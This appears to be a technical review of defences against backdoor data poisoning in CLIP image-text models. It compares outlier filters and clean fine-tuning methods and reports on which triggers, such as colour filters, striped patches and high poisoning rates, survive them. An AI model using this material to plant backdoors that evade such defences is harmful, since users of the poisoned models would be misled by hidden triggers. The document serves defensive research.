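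Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024) designed DAO for outlier detection, not for backdoors. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* derives it as an estimate of a ratio of local densities. On more than 800 synthetic and real datasets, DAO did significantly better than SLOF, the k-th neighbour distance and the original local outlier factor.

### Detection on CC3M

Huang and colleagues poisoned CC3M with a patch, a blended image, a striped pattern, a warp, an Instagram-style colour filter called Nashville, and clean-label poisons. They also planted several triggers at once, in one case with several targets. Scoring took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, excluding the time to train the first model.

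With a ResNet-50 image encoder, DAO's AUROC was about 0.99 for most triggers. General-purpose outlier detectors did well even without the refinements. Both the k-th neighbour distance and isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest, could outperform detectors designed for backdoors in image classifiers, including Anti-Backdoor Learning and Cognitive Distillation. Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest part of an image that gives the same model output and treats the image as suspicious if that part is very small. It is slow on a web-scale dataset because it runs an optimisation for each image.

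The results were weaker and more varied with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. DAO's AUROC was around 0.95 for some triggers and below 0.85 for at least one. This may be because the transformer learned some triggers less thoroughly, so its encoder left the triggered images closer to other images with the same content, where they are less isolated. If so, the filter would do worst where the backdoor is also weaker, but a different architecture later trained on the filtered data might learn the remaining triggers more thoroughly.

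The difference between an AUROC of 0.99 and one of 0.85 matters a great deal at these poisoning rates. Suppose that 3,000 of 3 million pairs are poisoned, and that a detector ranks 2,940 of the poisoned pairs (98%) above every benign pair but scatters the other 60 evenly among the benign ones. Its AUROC is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.99. If the defender removes the top-ranked 5% of the dataset, 57 poisoned pairs remain. If the detector scatters 30% of the poisoned pairs instead, its AUROC is 0.85 and about 850 remain, which is more than enough for a backdoor.

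Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on a poisoned version of CC12M, a web dataset with about four times as many pairs as CC3M. Size alone should not make an image less isolated, since the number of poisoned images in a batch depends on their share of the dataset. But the strength of a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned pairs than on their share, so the same detection rate gives less protection in a larger dataset. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a filter that misses 1% of the poisoned pairs leaves 30 in CC3M and 120 in CC12M. They didn't train a model on the filtered CC12M data, so the test doesn't show whether the backdoor would have survived.

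### How rare the poison has to be

The signal weakens when a batch contains enough poisoned images to be one another's neighbours. With k = 16, this happens when a poisoned image shares its batch with at least 16 others that have the same trigger. In batches of 1,024, about one in twenty poisoned images has that many others in its batch at a poisoning rate of 1%, and nearly nine in ten do at 2%.

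Huang and colleagues report in an appendix that detection still works when 10% of the pairs are poisoned, but this is true only with a larger k. Against the patch trigger at that rate, DAO's AUROC was 0.649 with k = 16 and reached 0.9998 only with k = 256. The appendix tests no other trigger at these rates.

If 10% of a batch of 1,024 images is poisoned, it contains about 102 poisoned images, and their 16 nearest neighbours are nearly all poisoned too. These neighbours are just as close to their own neighbours, so the ratio is near 1 and the images look ordinary. The plain k-th neighbour distance would probably do even worse, because the poisoned images would be in one of the densest parts of the batch. With k = 256, each poisoned image's neighbourhood must include at least 150 benign images from outside the poisoned cluster. These benign images are closer to one another than to the cluster,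 so the average ratio rises above 1 again.

A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate therefore has to choose k without knowing the size of the poisoned cluster it must exceed. This is a minor problem for a web-scale dataset. Poisoning 10% of CC3M would take about 300,000 pairs, and an attacker gains little from planting so many when a few hundred are enough. It matters more for small fine-tuning datasets, where an attacker might supply a tenth of the data fairly easily. Smaller batches could help, since a batch of 100 would contain only about ten poisoned images at a 10% poisoning rate, but they would give each benign image fewer natural neighbours.

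Natural data can be isolated in the same way. Huang, Erfani and colleagues report on their project page, *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, that the detector flagged placeholder pictures and other mismatched pairs in unpoisoned CC3M. It also flagged 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption, which act as a natural backdoor. The cake pictures make up about 0.03% of the dataset, so a batch of 1,024 usually contains at most one, which looks isolated despite its many copies elsewhere in the dataset.

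### Removal and retraining

To test whether filtering stops an attack, Huang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pairs and trained a new model on the rest. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% for the patch trigger, but it was still 9.6% for the Nashville filter trigger and 15% for the attack with several triggers and targets.

They removed 1% of the dataset for the patch. For the other triggers, the main text gives 5% and the appendix 5–10%, without a separate figure for each trigger. On CC3M, this is about 30,000 pairs for the patch and 150,000 to 300,000 for the others, most of them benign.

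Removing more data might not have stopped the two attacks that survived. In the example with 60 scattered pairs, doubling the cut from 5% to 10% reduces the survivors only from 57 to 54, because the filter ranks these pairs no higher than ordinary ones. A colour-filter trigger could plausibly leave some poisoned pairs scattered in this way, since many web photographs already have similar colours and could be their neighbours. The attack with several triggers may have survived for a different reason. Splitting the poison into groups makes each group rarer in a batch, which should help the detector, but each trigger can still work if a small number of its own pairs remain.

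DAO scores are little help in choosing how much data to remove. In principle, a score above 1 suggests an outlier, but the ordinary benign image in the table above scores 1.3, so a cut-off at 1 could remove a large part of a clean dataset. Removing a fixed percentage avoids this but discards the same amount of data whether or not the dataset has been poisoned.

### Two retests with opposite results

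In Chen and colleagues' comparison on CC3M, DAO caught between 93% and 98% of the poisoned pairs in five attacks, at poisoning rates between 0.3% and 0.6%. This broadly supports the original results, although some of the numbers are doubtful here too. The share caught in the patch attack is 98.16% at all four poisoning rates, which would be very unlikely in four separate experiments.

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026; not the team behind Anti-Backdoor Learning) later tested the same detector on 100,000 pairs from CC3M. It caught 4.8% of the patch poisons and flagged 4.95% of the clean pairs, so it did no better than picking pairs at random. A plain CLIPScore filter caught 97.4% of the same poisons while flagging a similar share of the clean pairs. Across 19 attacks, including many on models that generate text, the isolation detector caught an average of 7.4% of the poisons.

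The choice of encoder could explain the difference. Huang and colleagues' detector depends on a model that has learned the backdoor. A clean public CLIP would place the patched deer among other deer, where its neighbourhood would look normal. Li and colleagues designed their filter around a frozen public CLIP, and if they gave the isolation detector embeddings from the same model, its results should be close to chance. They also measured the density of image neighbourhoods as a separate signal. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, this signal picked out between 3% and 7% of the poisons for four of five attacks, which is also close to chance. If they instead gave the isolation detector embeddings from a model trained on the poisoned data, its failure is much more serious, because it would mean the original result does not carry over to a smaller dataset.

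The retraining results are inconclusive. After filtering with the isolation detector, the patch attack's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points, although more than 95% of the poisoned pairs were still in the data. TraceGuard removed every poisoned pair, but the success rate fell by only 37.5 points. The changes for all four filters in this test are multiples of 12.5 points, which suggests that each was measured on as few as eight test images.

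### Neighbours under a clean encoder

TraceGuard also uses neighbourhoods, but it compares them across images and captions. One of its six signals takes the ten images nearest to a given image and averages the similarity between their captions and its own:

$$S(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in \mathrm{NN}_k(i)}\langle T_i,T_j\rangle,\qquad k=10$$

In a clean encoder's embedding space, the patched deer's nearest neighbours are other deer, whose captions have little in common with "a photo of a banana", so its score is low. This signal requires the deer to stay near other deer, whereas Huang and colleagues' method requires the encoder to have moved it away from them. Other signals detect phrases that recur in many captions, or a phrase whose removal makes the caption fit the neighbours better. TraceGuard uses these signals to rank the pairs in five ways and looks for pairs near the top of several rankings.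 It then sets the amount to remove according to how clearly those pairs stand apart from the rest.

Li and colleagues found that TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned pairs and 5.4% of clean ones across the 19 attacks. It automatically chooses how many pairs to remove, but it still removed between 5% and 20% of the pairs in clean datasets.

TraceGuard also depends on the poisoning rate, but it works better when the rate is higher. Against BadCLIP++, an attack with an optimised trigger, it missed the poisoned pairs at all four rates tested below 5%. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 5% is 5,000 pairs, far more than a backdoor usually needs. Recurring phrases and shared neighbourhoods are easier to find when many pairs have them, while isolation in a batch is easiest to detect when the batch contains few poisoned pairs. A defender could run both filters and remove any pair that either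 one flags, but this would remove more benign pairs and require training an extra model to supply the embeddings.

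## Fine-tuning on clean data to break the link between trigger and target

Fine-tuning methods can help a defender who has a downloaded model and some clean pairs but not the training data, which filters need. They don't require the defender to find the poisoned pairs, so they don't depend on those pairs looking unusual.

### How CleanCLIP works

CleanCLIP adds a self-supervised loss to the contrastive loss. For each image $I_j$ in a batch of clean pairs, it makes a distorted copy $\tilde I_j$ with AutoAugment, a set of operations such as rotating the image or changing its colours. For each caption $T_j$, it makes a copy $\tilde T_j$ by replacing, inserting, swapping or deleting a few words. With the same letters for the embeddings, the self-supervised loss is

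$$\mathcal{L}_{SS}=-\frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau}}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

The image half trains the image encoder to pick out each image's own distorted copy among the copies of all the images in the batch. The text half does the same for captions. CleanCLIP minimises the weighted sum

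$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{SS}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the contrastive loss and both weights are normally 1.

Suppose a batch contains three clean images, one of them a deer, and τ is 0.1. If the deer has a similarity of 0.5 to its own distorted copy and 0.4 to each of the other two copies, the model gives the correct match a probability of 0.58, for a loss of 0.55. If the encoder becomes less sensitive to the distortion and the first similarity rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.01. Fine-tuning therefore favours an encoder whose embeddings depend on what the picture shows and change little when its surface does. (The numbers are invented.)

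None of the clean images contains the trigger, so this loss doesn't act on the trigger directly. The defence relies on the encoder becoming less sensitive to the trigger as it becomes less sensitive to the distortions, and to some extent this happens. CleanCLIP raised the average similarity between an image and a copy with the trigger added from 0.19 to about 0.7, close to the 0.8 of a clean model.

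The contrastive loss alone has little effect on the backdoor, because a poisoned model already matches clean images to their captions well, and its response to the patch doesn't affect the loss on images without one. The self-supervised loss alone does too much damage, because it doesn't keep the image embeddings near the matching captions. When the two are combined, the contrastive loss preserves this alignment while the self-supervised loss changes the image encoder.

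### The control experiment

Bansal and colleagues tested the two losses separately and together. They trained CLIP from scratch on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs, then fine-tuned it for ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, and its last column shows the range of clean accuracy.

| Training | Patch | Blended | Warp | Clean-label | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
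| Pretraining on poisoned data, contrastive loss (no defence) | 99.94 | 99.45 | 99.17 | 83.58 | 18.3–19.3 |
| Pretraining on poisoned data, both losses | 90.72 | 99.16 | 88.42 | 0.01 | 16.6–18.5 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data, contrastive loss | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 70.12 | 17.8–18.5 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data, self-supervised loss | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 11.1–13.4 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data, both losses (CleanCLIP) | 10.46 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 11.08 | 18.1–19.0 |

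CleanCLIP reduced the success rate of the patch attack from 99.94% to 10.46%, and clean accuracy fell by only one point. Fine-tuning with the contrastive loss alone left the success rate at 99.8%.

The second row shows the control experiment, in which the same two losses mostly failed on poisoned data. The encoder can satisfy both losses and still learn the backdoor, because a distorted copy of the patched deer usually still shows the patch, and the encoder can place both images near the banana captions. The clean-label attack is the exception, probably because it depends less on the patch.

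Much of CleanCLIP's effect therefore comes from its clean data, but clean data are not enough by themselves, given the 99.8% for contrastive fine-tuning. The control is an imperfect comparison because it changes the stage of training as well as the data. A closer test would fine-tune the same poisoned model with the same losses on data that still contain some poisoned pairs.

### How much clean data, and how clean

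CleanCLIP works much less well against patches when it has less clean data. The patch attack still succeeded 53% of the time after fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs and 50% after 50,000, compared with 10% after 100,000. The warp attack was easy to remove at every size, and succeeded less than 0.2% of the time even after fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs. AutoAugment mostly changes the whole image, so its distortions may resemble a warp or a blend more than a small patch.

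The amount of training may matter as well as the amount of data. If every run used the default ten passes, the model fine-tuned on 10,000 pairs received a tenth as many updates as the one fine-tuned on 100,000.

The clean pairs don't have to come from the original dataset. Bansal and colleagues also used 100,000 pairs from either COCO or SBU Captions, two other captioning datasets, and the average success rate over the four attacks fell to 9.8% with COCO and 6.9% with SBU. Clean accuracy fell to about 15%. The results for single attacks were erratic. The patch attack kept a success rate of 29% with COCO and 2.5% with SBU, while the blended attack had 0% with COCO and 20% with SBU. The average can therefore be a poor guide to how well the defence works against any one attack.

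It is hard to get a fully clean set from poisoned data. A random sample of 100,000 pairs from the poisoned CC3M would include about 50 of the 1,500 poisoned pairs. Singh, Croce and Hein tested a similar case in *Perturb and Recover*, adding 50 poisoned pairs to a clean set of 250,000 and fine-tuning with their own method. Fine-tuning still cut the attack success rate from 95.6% to 10.7%, but with no poisoned pairs in the set it cut the rate to 0.1%.

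A defender who has the original dataset could use a filter to choose the clean pairs. This is easier than filtering the dataset for training, because the defender can discard nearly everything. In the previous section's example, 60 of the 3,000 poisoned pairs were spread evenly among 3 million benign ones in the detector's ranking. If the defender kept only the 100,000 least suspicious pairs, about two of them would be poisoned. But the fine-tuning would then also depend, as the filter does, on most poisoned pairs looking unusual.

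### Models pretrained with self-supervision

CleanCLIP's success also depends on the loss used in pretraining. Some later variants of CLIP already include a self-supervised loss because it improves zero-shot accuracy. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) trained backdoored models with the contrastive loss, either alone or combined with the self-supervised loss, then applied CleanCLIP with 100,000 clean pairs. They tried up to 14 learning rates and counted a model as clean if the attack success rate was at most 5%.

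For models trained on 6 million pairs with the contrastive loss alone, cleaning did not reduce accuracy, which was 23.8% before and 24.0% after. For models trained with both losses, accuracy fell from 23.9% to 13.1%, a relative drop of 45%. The difference was smaller on CC3M, where accuracy rose from 16.0% to 16.5% with the contrastive loss alone and fell from 17.0% to 14.2% with both losses. Verma and colleagues found the same pattern with clean-label poisons and when they planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the public CLIP.

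A likely explanation is that the self-supervised loss has little left to change. A model pretrained with both losses on poisoned data already places images near their distorted copies but still responds to the patch, as the control experiment showed. Both losses therefore start low on clean data, and neither pushes the model away from the backdoor. Removing the backdoor takes a learning rate high enough to damage everything else the model has learned.

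These results are also better than a real defender could expect from CleanCLIP. Verma and colleagues measured the attack success rate after every pass and selected the most accurate model with a rate below 5%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this rate, so they have no direct way to choose the learning rate or decide when to stop. Someone who downloads a model may not know how its publisher pretrained it either.

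### CleanerCLIP and altered captions

Xun and colleagues argue that CleanCLIP's random word edits don't change the meaning enough to break the link between a trigger and the target text. CleanerCLIP adds a loss that uses more systematic word replacements.

For a caption such as "a brown dog chases a red ball on the beach", CleanerCLIP works as follows.

1. A parser picks out the subject, the verb, the object and their adjectives.
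2. CleanerCLIP builds a short, faithful caption from these parts: "brown dog chases red ball". If the original says very little, as in "a picture of an apple", it keeps only "apple".
3. It then makes a counterfactual caption by one of three kinds of replacement, chosen at random. It might change the adjectives ("striped dog chases wooden ball"), the verb ("brown dog paints red ball") or the nouns ("brown teapot chases red ladder"). The new words come from lists of 3,000 terms, compiled with the dictionary WordNet and ChatGPT.
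4. The added loss trains the model to place the image near the faithful caption and away from the counterfactual one.

With $P_i$ and $C_i$ for the embeddings of the faithful and counterfactual captions, and K for the number of captions altered, the image-to-text half of this loss is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{\langle I_i,P_i\rangle/t_p}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\langle I_i,P_j\rangle/t_p}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\langle I_i,C_k\rangle/t_n}}$$

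The other half starts from the text. Both temperatures are 0.3. (The printed formula has $C_i$ instead of $C_k$ in the last sum, probably by mistake.) Suppose the dog picture is the only one in the batch and has a similarity of 0.30 to the faithful caption and 0.25 to the counterfactual one. The loss is then 0.61. If training lowers the similarity to the counterfactual caption to 0.10, the loss falls to 0.41.

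It is less obvious why altering the captions should weaken a trigger in an image. Xun and colleagues reason that the attacker has tied the trigger to certain words, and that varying the words at random moves the text embeddings away from those of the triggered images. But few of the altered captions would mention bananas, so any effect on the banana captions must come mostly from general changes in the text encoder.

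Xun and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning the public CLIP on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and then defended the model with 500,000 clean pairs. The table gives the percentage success rates for the five standard attacks. Clean accuracy fell from about 59% to between 52% and 55% with both CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP.

| Attack | No defence | Contrastive loss only | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
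|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 91.28 | 62.14 | 1.88 | 0.45 |
| Blended | 68.70 | 40.45 | 13.29 | 12.84 |
| SIG (striped pattern) | 80.08 | 7.71 | 10.06 | 1.41 |
| WaNet (warp) | 91.83 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| SSBA (a different trigger for each image) | 50.08 | 3.82 | 3.87 | 1.06 |

CleanerCLIP had the lowest attack success rate every time, but it beat CleanCLIP by more than three points only for SIG. Its main advantage is against BadCLIP's optimised trigger. The blended trigger remained partly effective after CleanerCLIP, with the target still among the model's ten most likely classes for 47% of images with that trigger, even though ten classes are only 1% of ImageNet's thousand.

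Plain contrastive fine-tuning removed the warp backdoor almost completely in Xun and colleagues' test, but in the models that Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch, the attack still succeeded 98% of the time after it. The difference is probably due to how much training the attack and the defence each involved. Bansal and colleagues' attack made 64 passes over 3 million pairs, or 192 million in total, while their defence used only one million. Xun and colleagues' attack used 2.5 million and their defence 5 million, at more than four times the learning rate. Their clean pairs also appear to be the attacker's own 500,000 before poisoning, which a real defender would be unlikely to have. A backdoor planted by brief fine-tuning may be much easier to remove than one learned throughout pretraining.

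CleanerCLIP is meant for triggers in images. Xun and colleagues leave open whether it would work against triggers in text.

### Perturb and Recover

Singh and colleagues question whether CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss removes backdoors. They replaced the random noise in standard triggers with regular patterns: coloured stripes one pixel wide, faint triangles and the word "Watermarked". CleanCLIP was much less effective against these. For a striped patch, raising the weight of the self-supervised loss as high as 1,000 hardly reduced the attack success rate, but raising the learning rate by 50% reduced it from 62% to 17% and lowered accuracy by three points. They conclude that CleanCLIP works by moving the model's weights away from the poisoned state, whatever the direction, and not because of its loss.

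This conclusion is too strong, and another of their experiments is evidence against it. Adding stripes to CleanCLIP's distortions reduced the success rate of the blended stripes from 61.8% to 0.1%, but that of the "Watermarked" trigger only from 42.4% to 34.6%. The self-supervised loss evidently works well when the distortions resemble the trigger. Random noise may resemble AutoAugment's distortions closely enough to explain the good results against the standard triggers.

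Their own method, Perturb and Recover (PAR), doesn't use strong distortions. It pushes the embeddings of clean images and captions away from where the poisoned model placed them, while the contrastive loss restores the match between them. For images, with $I_j$ for the current embedding and $I_j^{P}$ for the poisoned model's, the average squared distance over a batch is

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert I_j-I_j^{P}\rVert^2=2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\langle I_j,I_j^{P}\rangle$$

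PAR averages this distance with the same distance for captions and subtracts the result from the contrastive loss. Each distance stops counting once it exceeds 2.15, and when both do, only the contrastive loss remains. At that threshold, the average similarity between old and new embeddings is about −0.08, so an image's new embedding is almost unrelated to its old one.

Meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. If training multiplied every image and caption embedding by −1, S would reach its maximum of 4, but every similarity between an image and a caption would stay the same, including the one between the patched deer and the banana caption. In practice, training breaks down the match between images and captions, so the contrastive loss rises steeply at first and recovers only once the embeddings have moved far enough. The model then relearns the ordinary links from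 the clean pairs, but not the trigger.

The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for the two methods on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Each method had 250,000 clean pairs that the attacker had not used. Singh and colleagues set PAR's threshold so that the model's accuracy was about the same after either method, roughly 53%, compared with 57–58% before cleaning.

| Trigger | No defence | CleanCLIP | PAR |
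|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, random noise | 99.2 | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| Patch, stripes | 99.8 | 62.3 | 42.4 |
| Blended noise | 99.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Blended stripes | 95.6 | 61.8 | 0.1 |
| Blended triangles | 85.7 | 48.7 | 10.3 |
| "Watermarked" | 95.6 | 42.4 | 18.1 |

PAR did better against all six triggers, but the striped patch still worked on more than 40% of images. Part of PAR's lead comes from its learning-rate schedule. When PAR used CleanCLIP's schedule, the blended stripes worked on 25.4% of images instead of 0.1%, and the striped patch worked on 51.5%.

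PAR's effectiveness also depends somewhat on the type of trigger. It adds random noise to some images and blanks out a patch covering 0.5–1% of others, a range that includes the size of the standard 16 × 16 trigger (0.51% of a 224 × 224 image). Against the blended stripes, the attack success rate was 18.7% with only the blank patches and 0.2% with only the noise. Singh and colleagues report no run without both the noise and the patches, so it is unclear how much the perturbation achieves by itself.

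The clean data can be artificial. Singh and colleagues used images that a text-to-image model generated from captions, which removes the need to vet pairs from the web. On a model with a transformer image encoder, 250,000 artificial pairs reduced the success rate of the striped patch to 15.9%, compared with 50.1% for real ones, but accuracy was four points lower. Using fewer real pairs weakened the defence. With a ResNet-50 and 50,000 pairs, the striped patch still had a success rate of 77%.

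Singh and colleagues also planted the backdoor a second time in a model that PAR had cleaned, to see whether a second cleaning would bring back the original backdoor. It did not, and the attack's success rate fell from 98.0% to 0.1%. They call this an adaptive attack, but the attacker doesn't design the trigger to get past PAR. The two cleanings together reduced clean accuracy from 58.6% to 48.2%.

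### InverTune

In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) first try to find out what the backdoor does, then change only the parts of the model that respond to it.

**Finding the target.** The defender computes a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes the model misclassify almost any image. In a backdoored model, such patterns tend to push images towards the attacker's target, even though they don't resemble the trigger. InverTune therefore compares how often the model predicts each class with and without the pattern, and takes the class with the largest increase:

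$$y_t=\arg\max_{y}\left(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\right)$$

In a model with "mushroom" as the target, the share of images assigned to that class rose by 97 percentage points. The only other noticeable rise was two points for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

**Reconstructing a trigger.** InverTune next searches for a mask m and a pattern t that turn an ordinary image x into one the model assigns to this class:

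$$\tilde{x}=m\odot t+(1-m)\odot x$$

Here ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel, so the pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1. The search rewards similarity to the target's caption and penalises large masks, visible changes to the picture and large shifts in the image embedding. The reconstructed trigger need not look like the attacker's, as long as it activates the same backdoor. For the six attacks tested, the reconstructed triggers had success rates between 76% and 91%.

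The last stage compares the model's internal activations with and without the reconstructed trigger. It selects the layers where they differ most, groups the neurons in those layers by how strongly they react, and updates only the most affected groups. One loss makes these neurons' activations the same with and without the trigger, while another preserves the similarities between clean images and captions.

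InverTune uses 50,000 images from ImageNet's training set, but its last stage needs only 64 clean examples. Against five standard attacks on a ResNet-50, it cut the attack success rate from 80–96% to about 1% or less, and clean accuracy was 53–56%. When Sun and colleagues skipped the reconstruction and tuned the neurons with the universal pattern, the average success rate over all six attacks was 53%, compared with 0.1% for the full method.

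The defender has to supply a list of possible targets, and Sun and colleagues used ImageNet's classes. CLIP can match images to any text, so an attacker might choose a target that is not on the list, such as a person's name. If the list contained a related class, the formula might still return it, as it did with "agaric". The formula also returns only one target, so if a model contained several backdoors with different targets, the defender would presumably have to repeat the procedure until no class stood out.

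### Repulsive prompt tuning

Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning (RVPT) inserts 50 learned vectors, called prompts, into each of the later layers of a transformer image encoder and leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024, *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*). The prompts influence how those layers process the image and amount to 0.27% of the model's parameters.

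The loss is $\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{FR}$, with α set to 2. The cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ trains the model to assign labelled images to the right classes. The feature-repelling loss $\mathcal{L}_{FR}$ is the similarity between the image's representations in the fine-tuned and original models, averaged over these layers, so minimising it drives the representations apart. Fine-tuning should therefore keep only the features that help to recognise the classes. PAR works on a similar principle, but changes all the weights and relies on captions rather than class labels to preserve the useful features.

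RVPT needs 16 labelled clean images per class, or 16,000 for ImageNet. Against five attacks, including a patch, a blend and a warp, it cut the attack success rate from between 60% and 99.8% to 0.11% or less, and accuracy hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the model classified triggered images correctly. With the patch trigger, the figure was 58.9% for RVPT, about the same as for a clean model, but only 39.7% for CleanCLIP, even though CleanCLIP had reduced the attack success rate to 23.8%. More than a third of the triggered images went to classes that were neither correct nor the attacker's target, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that the trigger is harmless.

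RVPT's labels make its task easier than CleanCLIP's. It trains a classifier for a fixed list of classes and suppresses features that don't help with them, so its accuracy on those classes is weak evidence of how well the model would work for other uses. Ordinary supervised training is also very effective against backdoors. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned image encoder on only 5,000 labelled ImageNet images, the success rate of all four attacks fell to 0%. Accuracy was just 13%, but it rose to about 41% with 50,000 images.

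Training only a new linear classifier on top of the unchanged encoder gives conflicting results. The patch attack succeeded 3% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' test and 90% of the time in Bansal and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues planted the backdoor by briefly fine-tuning the public CLIP, while Bansal and colleagues trained the poisoned encoder from scratch. The gap may therefore be another sign that brief poisoning leaves a weaker backdoor.

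### CleanCLIP as a baseline

All of these later papers use CleanCLIP as a baseline, and their results for it differ widely. The table shows the attack success rate (%) after CleanCLIP is applied, for the same three kinds of trigger.

| Source | Image encoder | Patch | Blended noise | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Xun and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 1.9 | 13.3 | 0.5 |
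| Singh and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 4.6 | 52.4 | 25.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 23.8 | 0.3 | 11.1 |

The strength of the original backdoor explains some of this. Before any defence, the blended-noise attack succeeded 69% of the time in Xun and colleagues' experiment and 96% of the time in Sun and colleagues'. The learning rate also matters. When Singh and colleagues tuned CleanCLIP against the striped patch, raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00003 cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 17% but also reduced accuracy from 55.5% to 49.8%. A paper that runs CleanCLIP at a low learning rate will therefore make it look good at preserving accuracy but weak at removing backdoors.

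The same applies to CleanerCLIP, for which the warp's attack success rate was 0.15% in its own paper and 10.9% in Sun and colleagues' comparison. Differences this large exceed most of the gaps between the newer methods, so InverTune's 0.09% and RVPT's 0.03% against the warp can't be used to rank the two. Those figures come from different encoders and different poisoned models, and neither paper tests the other method.

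## Training on poisoned data by changing which images and captions are matched

A defender with an untrusted dataset and no clean pairs can't use the fine-tuning methods, and CleanCLIP's losses mostly fail on poisoned data. Some defences instead change which images and captions the contrastive loss matches during pretraining. They are partly filters, because they estimate which captions fit, and partly representation-level defences, because they still train on suspect images and captions.

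### RoCLIP

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman proposed the first of these defences, RoCLIP, in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023). RoCLIP regularly replaces each image's caption with a similar one.

1. It fills a pool with the embeddings of random captions.
2. It distorts the training images and captions, for example by cropping images and changing their colours.
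3. On every K-th pass over the data, it finds the caption in the pool that is most similar to each image. The contrastive loss then matches the image with this caption instead of its own.
4. On the other passes, it trains on the original pairs.
5. As training continues, newer captions replace the oldest ones in the pool.

For a strong attack, K is 2, so every second pass uses substitute captions. On those passes, the patched deer image might get the caption "a deer in the snow", so the model doesn't learn to link the patch with bananas.

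The substitution works only while the encoder still places the patched deer image near other deer images. Once the model has learned the trigger, the most similar caption in the pool is probably one about bananas, so the substitution strengthens the backdoor. On every other pass, the model trains on the original pairs and can learn the trigger from them. This may be why longer training makes RoCLIP much less secure, as *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024) points out.

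RoCLIP also replaces good captions with vaguer or wrong ones. If one caption in 5,000 mentions deer, a pool of 10,000 captions has an 86% chance of containing at least one that does. For an animal mentioned in only one caption in 100,000, the chance is about 10%, so pictures of that animal usually get a caption about something else.

The substitution depends on a mismatch between the poisoned image and its caption. If the attacker puts the patch on real bananas with true captions, the substitute will be another caption about bananas, and the link between patch and target remains. The distortions don't depend on a mismatch, so they could still help.

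### SafeCLIP

*Better Safe than Sorry* introduces SafeCLIP, which avoids training the model to match the image and caption in suspicious pairs. It assumes that the model must not learn from many poisoned pairs even once. In a test with 0.01% poisoning, ordinary CLIP training made the poisoned pairs indistinguishable from benign ones after a single pass.

**Separate training.** For the first five passes, SafeCLIP trains the image encoder only on images and the text encoder only on captions. For an image $I_j$ with a distorted copy $\tilde I_j$, the loss is

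$$-\log\frac{e^{\langle \mathrm{NN}(I_j),\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle \mathrm{NN}(I_j),\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau}}$$

where $\mathrm{NN}(I_j)$ is the most similar image embedding in a random pool. Where CleanCLIP would use the image itself, SafeCLIP uses a neighbour, which is more likely to be a deer without a patch. This keeps the patched images from forming a cluster of their own.

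SafeCLIP then trains once on all pairs with the contrastive loss, at a learning rate of 0.000005, a hundredth of the normal rate. This links large groups of similar images and captions, such as photos of deer and captions about deer, but barely affects the few poisoned pairs.

To split the data into safe and risky pairs, the method fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the pairs' cosine similarities. A pair counts as safe if the probability that it belongs to the Gaussian with the higher mean exceeds 0.9, and risky otherwise.

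During mixed training, SafeCLIP applies the contrastive loss only to the safe pairs, which it also augments. The risky images continue to train only the image encoder, and the risky captions only the text encoder. After each pass through the data, SafeCLIP rescores the pairs and enlarges the safe set by one percentage point of the dataset. Rescoring can remove a poisoned pair that had entered the safe set.

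The first safe set held only 11.4% of CC1M (a random million pairs from CC3M) and 17.8% of CC3M itself. On CC1M, it included at most about four of the 500 poisoned pairs. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 enlarged the safe set to 45% of the data but let in 17 times as many poisoned pairs.

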